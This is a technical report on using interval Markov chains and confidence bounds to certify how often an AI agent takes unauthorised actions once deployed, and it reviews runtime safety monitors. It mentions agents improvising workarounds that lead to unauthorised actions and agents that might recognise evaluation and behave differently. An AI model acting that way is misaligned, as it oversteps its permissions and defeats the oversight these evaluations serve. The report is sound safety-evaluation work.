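# Worst-case analysis with interval transition probabilities, and what it can say about AI agents in deployment

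## Uncertain probabilities, evaluation and deployment: the background

Worst-case analysis with interval transition probabilities bounds how badly a step-by-step process can turn out when nobody knows the exact probability of each step. The analyst describes the process as a set of situations with a probability for every move between them, replaces each uncertain probability with a range, and computes the worst result possible for any values within those ranges. The method comes from operations research and artificial intelligence, and computer scientists also use it to verify systems whose behaviour is partly random.

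In this report, an AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and responding to the results. Before release, a developer typically runs the agent on a batch of test tasks and counts how often it does something it should not. That count describes the agent's behavior in the test, but the people deciding about the agent want to know how it will behave in deployment, where users, tools and tasks may all be different. Interval analysis can extend the test result to deployment, provided someone states how far each probability may differ between the two. The hard part is determining where those ranges should come from and which of them can be estimated from data.

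### States, actions and transition probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. States are the situations the process can be in, and actions are the options available in each state. A transition probability is the chance of moving to a particular next state, given the present state and the action taken. Rewards are numbers collected along the way that represent whatever the analyst cares about. The process is called "Markov" because the model assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process reached the present state.

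A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), calculates the chance of moving to a given state by multiplying the chance that the policy picks each action by the chance that the action leads to that state, then adding up over the actions. Suppose that after a tool failure an agent retries 90% of the time and otherwise improvises a workaround, and that a retry leads to an unauthorised action 1% of the time and a workaround does so 41% of the time. The chain's probability of an unauthorised action is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, a single figure that mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses.

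The same imaginary agent will serve as the example from here on. It is either Working (W) or Recovering from a tool failure (R), until the run ends because the task is Done (D) or because the agent has taken an Unauthorised action (U). Every run starts in W. Suppose 1,840 evaluation runs gave these counts:

| From | to W | to R | to D | to U | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (W) | – | 200 (10%) | 1,796 (89.8%) | 4 (0.2%) | 2,000 |
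| Recovering (R) | 160 (80%) | – | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 200 |

There are more visits to W than runs because 160 recoveries sent the agent back to work.

Write x for the chance that a run now in W will end in U, and y for the same chance from R. From W the agent can go to U directly, with probability 0.002, or go to R, with probability 0.1, and fail from there. From R it can go to U directly, with probability 0.05, or return to W, with probability 0.8, and fail later. Moves to D add nothing, since the run is then safely over. So

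x = 0.002 + 0.1y
y = 0.05 + 0.8x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.007 + 0.08x, hence 0.92x = 0.007 and x = 0.0076, or 0.76%. From R the chance is much higher: y is about 5.6%. (In the language of rewards, x is the expected reward of a run that collects 1 on entering U and nothing anywhere else.)

Of the 1,840 observed runs, 14 failed, which is also 0.76%. The two figures agree because a chain fitted to the observed proportions reproduces the average number of visits to each state per run, and therefore the observed share of runs that fail. The model adds nothing to counting as an estimate of the failure rate under test conditions, but it is useful because it breaks that rate into parts. Ten of the 14 failures came from state R, which the agent visited only a tenth as often as W, and the equations give the failure rate that would result if any one of the parts were different.

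### Intervals in place of single numbers

The 5% in the bottom row is based on ten events. An analyst might prefer to give only a range, such as 3% to 7% (illustrative figures), and leave the rest of the table unchanged, except for the chance of going from R to D, which changes so that the chances out of R still add up to one. If q is the chance of going from R to U, the two equations reduce to 0.92x = 0.002 + 0.1q. The failure probability is 0.54% at q = 0.03 and 0.98% at q = 0.07.

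An interval MDP gives a lower and upper bound for each transition probability instead of an exact value. With the policy fixed, it is an interval Markov chain. The uncertainty set contains every assignment of transition probabilities that respects the bounds and sums to one for each state and action. The literature describes an opponent, "nature", who picks the least favourable member of that set. This is a way of phrasing a maximisation and does not assume that the world is hostile. The worst-case bound is the highest failure probability that any member of the set gives, here 0.98%. If the analyst measures success by reward, the bound is the lowest expected reward.

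With one interval, the worst case is obvious. With intervals on every row, finding it takes a little more work, because raising one probability means lowering others, and the most damaging adjustment depends on what can happen after each state. A short algorithm finds the worst case, and for sets of this kind it needs little computation.

The upper bound on the failure probability is guaranteed to hold only if the true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set. Otherwise, the true failure probability may be higher than the bound, even if the calculation is correct.

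### Known odds and unknown odds

Unlike a probability distribution over an unknown number, an interval gives only the number's bounds and assigns no weights to the values within them. A range of 3% to 7%, for example, does not make 5% more likely than 7%. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether a sensible person may decline to assign such weights.

In Econport's version of the classic example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and a correct bet on the colour drawn wins $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered "red or yellow" against "black or yellow", many of the same people choose the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow appears on both sides and cancels. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk,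 Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people have no wish to correct them. He described these people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

A draw from an urn is random even when we know the share of black balls. If we don't know the share, the odds are also unknown. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) follows decision analysis in calling the randomness of the draw "uncertainty" and the lack of knowledge about the odds "ambiguity". The standard term "uncertainty set" departs from this convention, because the set represents ambiguity.

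Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989) supplied the rule that interval analysis uses. The rule values each act at its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions, and prefers the act for which this value is highest. Suppose the set contains every possible mix of black and yellow balls. A bet on red is then worth $33.33 and a bet on black nothing, since there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 whatever the mix, and one on "red or yellow" only $33.33. The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people do. A narrower set gives the same result. If there are between 20 and 40 black balls, the bet on black is worth $22.22 at worst, still less than red, and "red or yellow" is worth $55.56, still less than "black or yellow". This narrower set is closer to Ellsberg's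 description. How cautious the rule is depends entirely on how large the set is.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences follow the rule for some closed, convex set of probabilities exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of these are routine, such as consistency and preferring what is better in every case. Two are more substantive. The first is aversion to uncertainty, which means that hedging between two equally good acts by mixing them is at least as good as choosing either one. The second, weaker than the classical axiom it replaces, requires that mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. The theorem supports the form of the rule, but it derives the set from a person's choices and does not establish what the set should be. Iyengar points out this gap in this whole line of economic work.

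A Bayesian would object that the worst-case rule lets one member of the set determine the result, however implausible that member is, and would instead put a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities and average. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) argue in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this requires complete knowledge of that prior distribution, which makes it hard to apply in practice. The disagreement is about whether anyone has a basis for choosing the weights, and there is often little basis when an agent moves into conditions that nobody has sampled. A bound over the set at least holds for all readers who accept the set, even if they would weight its members differently.

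### Where the method came from, and its two uses

Interest in MDPs with uncertain probabilities goes back at least to Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a technical report from MIT. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem as a game, with one version in which the unknown probabilities turn out as badly as possible and another in which they turn out as well as possible. They also gave a Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the permitted probabilities by linear inequalities. They thought this suited both statistical confidence limits and statements of likelihood in ordinary language, so the same calculation could use intervals that came from measurement or from someone's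 judgement.

Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced intervals themselves to the artificial intelligence literature in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a report that became a journal article in 2000. They also intended the intervals to cover the differences in transition probabilities that can arise when a modeller groups many concrete situations into one state. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the method to the probability of reaching a given state, as in the example's question about U.

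Iyengar complained that earlier authors, including Satia and Lave, took the set of permitted probabilities as given and did not discuss how to construct it. Iyengar (2005) builds the set from confidence regions, which are statistical ranges around an estimate. It also identifies the condition that keeps the calculation simple, called rectangularity, under which the choice of probabilities at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently reached much the same computational results. In their earlier paper, they warned that interval models can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies, and they preferred sets built from the likelihood of the data. The warning deserves to be taken seriously, but intervals have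 a practical advantage for outside scrutiny because a reader can dispute a single range without redoing the statistics.

Most of this work aims to choose the policy with the best worst case, where each policy is judged under the allowed transition probabilities that are worst for it. Certifying an agent instead means evaluating a fixed policy, which is whatever the trained model does with its instructions and tools. The evaluator does not choose that policy, so the only optimisation left is over the transition probabilities. Givan and colleagues give one procedure for computing upper and lower bounds on the performance of a given policy and another for finding a policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui likewise give a separate recursion for evaluating a strategy already chosen.

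Someone who has evaluation runs of a finished agent is trying to certify it. The other problem arises when the developer can still change how the agent behaves, for instance whether it retries after a tool failure or hands the task to a person. Any such change gives a new policy and so a new chain, and the old counts from the states it affects no longer estimate the new transition probabilities.

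### Sampling error and distribution shift

The probabilities in the table can differ from those in deployment for two reasons. Sampling error is the gap between an estimated probability and the true one that arises from using finitely many runs under unchanged conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the true probabilities in evaluation and those in deployment. An interval may cover either or both. The part that covers sampling error is its sampling width, and the part added to cover distribution shift is its shift width.

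The step from W to R illustrates the difference. With 200 tool failures in 2,000 visits, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.3 percentage points, so an interval for sampling error alone runs from about 8.7% to 11.3%. At the top of that range, with the other estimates held fixed and D absorbing the change, the chance of an unauthorised action rises from 0.76% to 0.84%. If tools fail twice as often in deployment as in the test, the equation for x becomes x = 0.002 + 0.2y, and the chance rises to 1.43%, nearly double the estimate and well above the 0.84% bound.

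More evaluation would not have helped, because it would only have measured the tool-failure rate in the test more precisely, and the rate in deployment is different. The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so a hundred times as many runs with the same proportions would cut it to 0.13 points and lower the bound to 0.77%. The deployed agent would still fail in 1.43% of its runs.

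The founding papers deal mainly with sampling error. For example, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a history of observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over that region. The guarantee applies to the process that produced the history. Nilim and El Ghaoui come closest to addressing a process that changes. They write that accurate confidence sets are much easier to develop when the transition probabilities stay constant over time, and that estimating a meaningful set for varying probabilities is difficult. They therefore derive their sets as if the probabilities were constant, then let the probabilities vary within those sets from step to step. They are concerned with change during the process, but the same difficulty applies to a move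 from test to deployment. A set computed from data depends on the conditions under which the data were collected, and letting the probabilities vary within the set does not make it any larger.

The worst-case calculation does not distinguish between the two widths. It uses only a lower and an upper probability for each step, so the same numbers give the same bound wherever they came from. An analyst who feared a doubling of tool failures might enter 8.7% to 20% for the step from W to R. The counts support that interval only up to 11.3%, and the analyst chose to add the remaining 8.7 points.

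## Choosing the states and deciding what the probabilities describe

The example counted transitions between four states that were given in advance. A real transcript contains prompts, tool calls, file contents and error messages, and few runs pass through the same situations. Someone therefore has to group these situations into a small number of states before counting transitions. This grouping, called the abstraction, determines what each transition probability refers to and therefore what an interval around it must cover.

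### From transcripts to states

Analysts often define states with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation at a given moment. Situations with the same answers to every question share a state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses predicates to build a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. Its main example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The example uses three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These give eight possible combinations of answers, and someone who knows the domain removes any that cannot occur. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen and the time limit has passed.

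Software then translates each recorded run into a sequence of states and counts the moves between them. In the stove chain, the probability of going from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" is 31/184, or 16.85%.

A move that never occurred in the recorded runs would get a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation to every move that the domain permits, a technique called smoothing. Moves that the domain rules out, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision, stay at zero. Smoothing has a visible effect when failures are rare. In the example, the analyst raises the failure probability from 0.76% to 0.86% just by adding one observation to each of the three possible moves out of W and out of R.

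The states also have to include every way a run can end. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, sort each step of an agent's run into five risk levels, from SAFE to VIOLATED, and VIOLATED is the only state a run cannot leave. In their chain, every agent therefore eventually commits a violation. They warn against reading too much into this result, since agents finish their tasks and stop, and they rely instead on the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The example agent would have the same problem if we deleted state D and divided its probability among the other moves.

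Some methods leave the choice of states to software. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which clusters steps by features such as tool type and error code. In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. An algorithm then arranges the categorised runs in a tree and merges its nodes to form a Markov chain. These methods save labour and may pick up distinctions that nobody thought to write down. However, a Markov chain needs the steps grouped into one state to have similar futures, and steps that look similar can lead to different outcomes. Hand-written predicates also have the advantage that an outside reviewer can read and challenge them.

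The recorded value of a predicate may be wrong, whoever chose the predicate. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the chance of a policy violation when detectors, such as one that looks for personal data, sometimes fail. They do not assume that the errors are independent. If the program that labels unauthorised actions in our example missed one in five, the 14 recorded failures would correspond to about 17.5 real ones, and the failure rate would be 0.95%. A program can also record violations that did no harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but cannot detect whether the agent had removed that data from the email, so some of the violations they counted may have been harmless.

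### What ProbGuard achieved with 30 runs

While an agent is running, ProbGuard finds the agent's current state in the learned chain and computes the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned each task's chain from 30 runs. Without a monitor, 40.63% of outcomes were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes to 2.60%, but completions fell to 10.42%, so leaving tasks unfinished accounted for much of the gain in safety. Warnings at the same threshold struck a better balance between safety and completion, with 14.07% of outcomes unsafe and 47.74% of tasks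 completed.

They also tested the monitor on seven driving scenarios in a simulator for Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and uses no language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations. The earliest warning in the study came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate was 100%.

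A monitor can be useful even if its chain only ranks situations correctly by danger. Bounding a failure rate also requires accurate probabilities, and 30 runs are far too few for that. The paper's formal guarantee is that the safety probability computed from the learned chain will be within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence. By the paper's analysis, this would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. In driving, a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property would take 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues state that they chose a small budget to test whether the warnings were useful and did not try to certify the chains. Even a chain that met the guarantee would be too imprecise for our example, where an error of 0.1 is about 13 times the failure rate.

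The stronger version of the guarantee can't be obtained in driving because the chain's conditioning number is too large. This number measures how much an error in a single transition probability can grow in the final answer. It was between 1 and 481 for the household chains and about 10^7 to 10^8 for the driving chains. The driving simulator records a state every tenth of a second, so the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and moves to other states with probabilities below 0.00001.

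Suppose, for example, that at each step a car has a 0.00001 chance of crashing and the same chance of getting clear of the danger, and otherwise stays where it is. Its overall chance of crashing is 50%. If the chance of crashing at each step is really 0.00002, the overall chance is 67%, so an error of 0.00001 moves the result by 17 percentage points. The length of a step is therefore part of the abstraction too. Recording a step only when the state changes removes the long waits without changing the chance of ever crashing, but it doesn't increase the small number of informative moves in the data.

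More runs would not fix a poor choice of states. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee bounds the estimation error but does not cover an abstraction that leaves out something important. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on agents. They also found that the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons, and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

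AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) has a similar purpose. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists it among the tools that move from static evaluation towards checking agents as they run, and observes that most such work provides local safeguards without linking them to requirements, simulation and evidence that an auditor could use. A runtime check can at best supplement the analysis of someone who has to state a failure rate before release. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it during monitoring, so its predictions use the probabilities from the recorded runs.

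### The environment alone, or agent and environment together

ProbGuard's chain describes what the agent and its surroundings do together. The alternative is to model only the environment, as an MDP, and treat the language model as the policy. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this. It converts a state into a prompt, sends the prompt to the language model, reads an action from the reply, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this until there are no new states. Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, then computes the exact probability of failure.

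One of their test environments is Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where the agent slips sideways about two times in three. Four of the five small open models tested had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a 0% chance. Its chain contained only four states and ten transitions, as would happen if the model always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top row. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so a policy confined to those four states never reaches it, even though it never falls in.

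These results are exact because nothing had to be estimated. The researchers wrote the environment's probabilities themselves and fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The policy is memoryless, meaning it sees only a description of the current state. A deployed agent usually has its earlier steps in its context, so an accurate state would have to include them, and the number of states would grow enormously. Few people could write down the transition probabilities of a company's email system and the staff who use it. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) also requires a formal model of the environment. It adds that a language model may pick the best action in individual states and still not reach its target over a full run.

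A middle course is to use the transcripts to estimate the agent's choices and the environment's responses separately. In the example, the 5% chance of going from R to U combined retries (90% of the time, with a 1% risk) and improvised workarounds (10% of the time, with a 41% risk). The chance would rise to 9% if the agent improvised 20% of the time, or if it behaved as before but workarounds led to unauthorised actions 81% of the time, perhaps because an administrator had tightened the permissions. A joint chain has one entry for both cases, whereas separate estimates let an analyst widen the interval for whichever part they expect to change.

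*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides distribution shift into five sources. The taxonomy starts from a single step of interaction, in which the environment is in a state, the agent receives an observation and acts, the state changes, and a reward follows. Each part has its own probability distribution, and a shift occurs only if at least one of these distributions changes. The table gives illustrative examples of the five sources for an AI agent and shows where each change would appear in the two kinds of model.

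| Source of shift | Example | Environment model with separate policy | Joint chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Users bring different tasks | Starting probabilities | Starting probabilities |
| Observations | A tool shortens its error messages | The policy's action probabilities | Transition probabilities |
| Policy implementation | The provider runs a compressed copy of the model | The policy's action probabilities | Transition probabilities |
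| Dynamics | Tools fail more often | The environment's transition probabilities | Transition probabilities |
| Rewards | The developer adopts a stricter definition of failure | Rewards | Rewards, or which outcomes count as U |

Wibowo and colleagues use "policy implementation" to mean the conditions under which a given policy runs, such as numerical precision, pruning or hardware. They do not count an update to the policy's parameters as a shift, but someone certifying an agent still has to treat the updated policy as a new one. None of the studies they mapped in detail tested a change in observations or in policy implementation, although a deployed agent could easily face either.

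Knowing the five sources is not enough to identify one from its effects. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, and the camera shows a mirror image. The camera reports "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so nobody could detect from the initial observations that two sources have changed. Likewise, an analyst who sees the chance of moving from R to U rise to 9% cannot tell from that number whether the agent or the permissions changed.

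Every run in the example starts in W, whatever the user has asked for, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot affect the initial-state probabilities. It will instead change the probabilities of moving out of W and R, because those states contain many different situations.

### When one state contains different histories

Grouping situations into states can break the Markov property. Two runs may reach the same state with different histories, and the history may affect what happens next. The transition probability out of that state is then an average over histories, and it changes when some histories become more common, even if the agent's behavior after each history stays the same.

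Suppose that a second tool failure in the same run is far more dangerous than the first, perhaps because the agent starts looking for a way around the broken tool. The 200 visits to R might divide as follows:

| Visits to R | to W | to D | to U | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool failure in the run | 148 | 30 | 6 (3.3%) | 184 |
| Later tool failure | 12 | 0 | 4 (25%) | 16 |

The totals are the same as in the original table. If the moves out of W do not depend on earlier failures, the 5% chance of going from R to U is a weighted average of 3.3% and the 25% chance for later failures, which have a weight of 8%.

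If tools fail twice as often, as in the earlier illustration of distribution shift, more runs have a second failure, and later failures make up 16% of the visits to R. The average chance of going from R to U rises to 6.7%. Tracking first and later failures separately gives an overall failure probability of 1.84%, while the original model, which fixes the chance of going from R to U at 5%, gives 1.43%. An analyst who correctly allowed for the doubling of tool failures but left the row for R as measured would report a bound that was too low. The correct model needs two more states, one for recovering from a later failure and one for working after a failure, so that it still records the earlier failure when the agent returns to work.

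Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, covering 40 simulated tasks in four categories. Across all categories, an agent at the MILD risk level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, with a 95% interval of 11% to 16%. In research and communication tasks, an agent at that level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the five-step chance was below 5% from any level. The chance at the next step can't be higher than the chance over five, so the true value for those two categories lies below the pooled interval. The interval is a reasonable estimate for this mixture of tasks, but a company that used the agent only for correspondence would face very different odds.

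Pooling reversed the order of the risk levels. MILD appeared more dangerous than CRITICAL, with a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 29.5%, because MILD states were more common in the communication tasks. Within each category, higher levels were more dangerous, as expected.

Part of the remedy is to include relevant history in the state. Dhodapkar and Pishori's underlying states record the most sensitive data the agent has read and the most powerful tool it has used so far, so an agent that has seen a password does not return to a harmless state when it opens another file. The next state still depended partly on earlier ones. Their model predicted it correctly 75.3% of the time from the current state alone, 81.6% with the previous state added and 83.6% with the last three, and a statistical test rejected the Markov property (p < 0.001). They kept the simpler model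 because a monitor that also used the previous state caught the same share of violations (94.7%) and had the same false alarm rate (11.8%). That is a sensible choice for a monitor, but someone computing a bound also needs the probabilities to be right.

### Testing the states, and the price of finer ones

The most direct test is to split a state by some feature of the history and compare what happens next. In the example, 4 of 16 later failures led to an unauthorised action, compared with 6 of 184 first failures. If history made no difference, four or more of the ten unauthorised actions would fall among the later failures only about 0.4% of the time, so the analyst has good reason to split R.

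There are also general tests. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), for example, covers testing for the Markov property in records of sequential decisions. TraceToChain uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each additional parameter, to compare a model based only on the current state with one that also uses the previous state. It also checks whether runs set aside for testing take as long to succeed as the fitted chain predicts. If either test fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises dividing the runs into groups before pooling their counts. The fitted chains passed the timing check on all seven controlled frameworks tried, but the method has not yet been tested on raw transcripts from the standard agent benchmarks.

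In our example, TraceToChain's comparison of models would miss the problem because the agent always enters R from W, so the previous state is the same for a first failure and a later one. Splitting R by whether the run has already had a failure reveals the problem. The split improves the fit by 12.8 on the criterion's scale, against a penalty of 4 for two more parameters. But an analyst would have to suspect that repeated failures matter to try this split. No test can compare histories that never occurred in evaluation, and there may be a whole class of these if the agent recognises when it is being tested.

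Finer states leave less data for each one. Ten predicates allow 1,024 states, so the 2,200 visits to W and R in the example would average about two per state. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that roughly 200 runs were enough for stable estimates with five risk levels, which have at most 25 transition probabilities. They expected further runs to help mainly with their full set of 60 states, which could have up to 3,600 transition probabilities.

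The later failures in the example are already hard to measure precisely. With 4 unauthorised actions in 16 visits, a 95% interval for the true chance runs from about 7% to 52%. The analyst could instead keep R as one state and widen its interval to cover any mixture of first and later failures, from 3.3% to 25%. If we treat those two estimates as exact and leave tool failures at their original rate, the worst-case bound is 2.9%, nearly four times the observed failure rate. Splitting R is better when both histories are common enough to measure. When one is rare, the interval will be wide either way, but keeping a single state avoids appearing to have measured the rare one.

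## Estimating the intervals from evaluation runs

The interval for later tool failures was wide, from 7% to 52%, because it came from only 16 visits. More visits would narrow it by an amount that depends on the formula and the chosen confidence level. The standard formulas all assume that conditions stay the same, so the width they give accounts for sampling error but not for a shift in conditions.

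### Hoeffding's inequality

Take one move, such as the step from W to R. Each visit to W scores 1 if the agent makes that move and 0 if it does not. If the Markov property holds and conditions do not change, the scores are independent and each has the same chance p of being 1. After N visits, the observed share will usually be close to p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it is far away: the chance that the two differ by h or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nh²). An analyst who accepts an error rate g sets this equal to g and solves for h:

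2·exp(−2Nh²) = g

h = √( ln(2/g) / (2N) )

The interval extends its half-width h on either side of the observed share, stopping at 0 and 1. If the analyst repeated the whole evaluation many times, at most a share g of the intervals would miss p. This limits how often the procedure fails, but does not give the probability that any particular interval contains p.

Reducing the error rate takes far fewer extra visits than narrowing the interval, because g appears inside a logarithm.

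### One error rate for the whole model

A worst-case bound requires every interval to contain the true probability. The chance that at least one of six intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. This rule, the union bound, holds even when the errors are related, as they are for transitions out of the same state. To have 95% confidence in the whole model, the analyst therefore gives each of the six transitions an error rate of 0.05/6, or about 0.83%. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) divides the error rate this way and concludes that the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP with at least the stated confidence.

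With g = 0.05/6, ln(2/g) is 5.48. The half-width is 0.037 at W, which has 2,000 visits, and 0.117 at R, which has 200. Covering only a single transition at 95% confidence would give a half-width of 0.030 at W, so covering all six adds only 0.007.

The analyst has to divide the error rate by the number of transitions before putting it into the formula. As printed, the procedure in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) divides the half-width instead. For the step from W to R, that would give an interval of about half a percentage point on either side of the estimate, which would contain the true value only about 55% of the time.

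The analyst need not split the error rate equally. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) look for transitions whose exact probability has no effect on the result and assign none of the error rate to them. In the example, an upper bound on failure needs only the upper ends of the intervals for four moves (W to U, W to R, R to U and R to W), since D takes whatever probability remains. Each upper end can then have an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 0.42% when the analyst splits 5% equally across both ends of six intervals.

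### Exact and Wilson intervals

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so its interval must be wide enough for the most variable case, a probability near one half. Rare events vary far less. Four failures in 2,000 visits would be very surprising if the true chance were 3%, yet Hoeffding's interval extends to 3.9%.

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of four or fewer failures in 2,000 visits is g/2. Its lower end is the value at which the probability of four or more failures is g/2. For the step from W to U, the interval runs from 0.03% to 0.64%.

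| Move | Observed | Hoeffding interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| W to R | 10% | 6.3% to 13.7% | 8.3% to 11.9% |
| W to D | 89.8% | 86.1% to 93.5% | 87.9% to 91.5% |
| W to U | 0.2% | 0% to 3.9% | 0.03% to 0.64% |
| R to W | 80% | 68.3% to 91.7% | 71.6% to 86.9% |
| R to D | 15% | 3.3% to 26.7% | 9.0% to 22.8% |
| R to U | 5% | 0% to 16.7% | 1.8% to 10.5% |

Both columns use the same data and give 95% confidence for the whole model, but the choice of formula changes the worst-case bound on failure from about 6% to about 2%.

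The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation. It keeps every p whose distance from the observed share is at most z·√(p(1−p)/N), where z is the normal quantile for the chosen error rate, here 2.64. Solving for p, with s for the observed share, gives the two ends:

( s + z²/2N ± z·√( s(1−s)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

Meggendorfer and colleagues reject this version because it reaches the intended confidence level only on average over the possible values of p. They recommend a continuity correction, which first subtracts 1/(2N) from the distance. They state that the corrected interval reaches the intended confidence level for every p. They found that the corrected interval needs fewer samples than the exact interval when p is near one half, but that the exact interval is narrower when p is near 0 or 1.

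Even with the correction, the interval can miss the true chance more often than it should when events are rare and the permitted error rate is low. For 4 failures in 2,000, it runs from 0.047% to 0.73%. If the true chance were 0.046%, four or more failures would still occur about 1.4% of the time, and the interval would miss each time, although only 0.83% is permitted. The upper end is cautious, so this does little harm to a bound on failure. The exact interval avoids the problem and has a lower upper end, so it is the better choice for rare failures.

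### Bounds on a whole distribution

Separate intervals ignore the fact that the probabilities out of a state add up to one. An alternative is to bound the distance between the whole observed distribution and the true one. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all the next states. Weissman and colleagues (2003) proved the usual bound, which *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses for unknown transition probabilities. With k possible next states, the chance of an L1 distance of ε or more is at most

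(2^k − 2)·exp(−Nε²/2)

Half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. In the example, each state has three possible next states, and an error rate of 2.5% per state gives a total variation distance of 0.037 at W. Because that distance equals the Hoeffding half-width and there are three next states, the two methods allow exactly the same distributions.

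The Hoeffding intervals and the bound on the whole distribution differ when a state has more next states. Suppose W had ten, with the same number of visits and the same error rate. The Hoeffding half-width would be 4.1 points for each move, so nature could raise five of the probabilities by that much and lower the other five, moving about 20 points toward the dangerous states. The bound on the whole distribution would let it move only 5.2 points. However, nature could put all 5.2 points on one rare failure, which an exact interval for that failure would rule out. Exact intervals are therefore better when a state's danger lies in one rare move, while the bound on the whole distribution suits a state with many moderately common next states.

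*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) derives tighter L1 bounds from bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Meggendorfer and colleagues still prefer separate estimates, because the L1 method needs many more samples as the number of next states grows.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analyst updates a prior distribution over p with the counts and reports a range that holds, say, 95% of the resulting probability. This directly gives the probability that p lies in the range, which is what many readers want. The analyst can also use earlier knowledge, such as counts from a previous version of the agent, and the update does not depend on why the analyst stopped collecting data.

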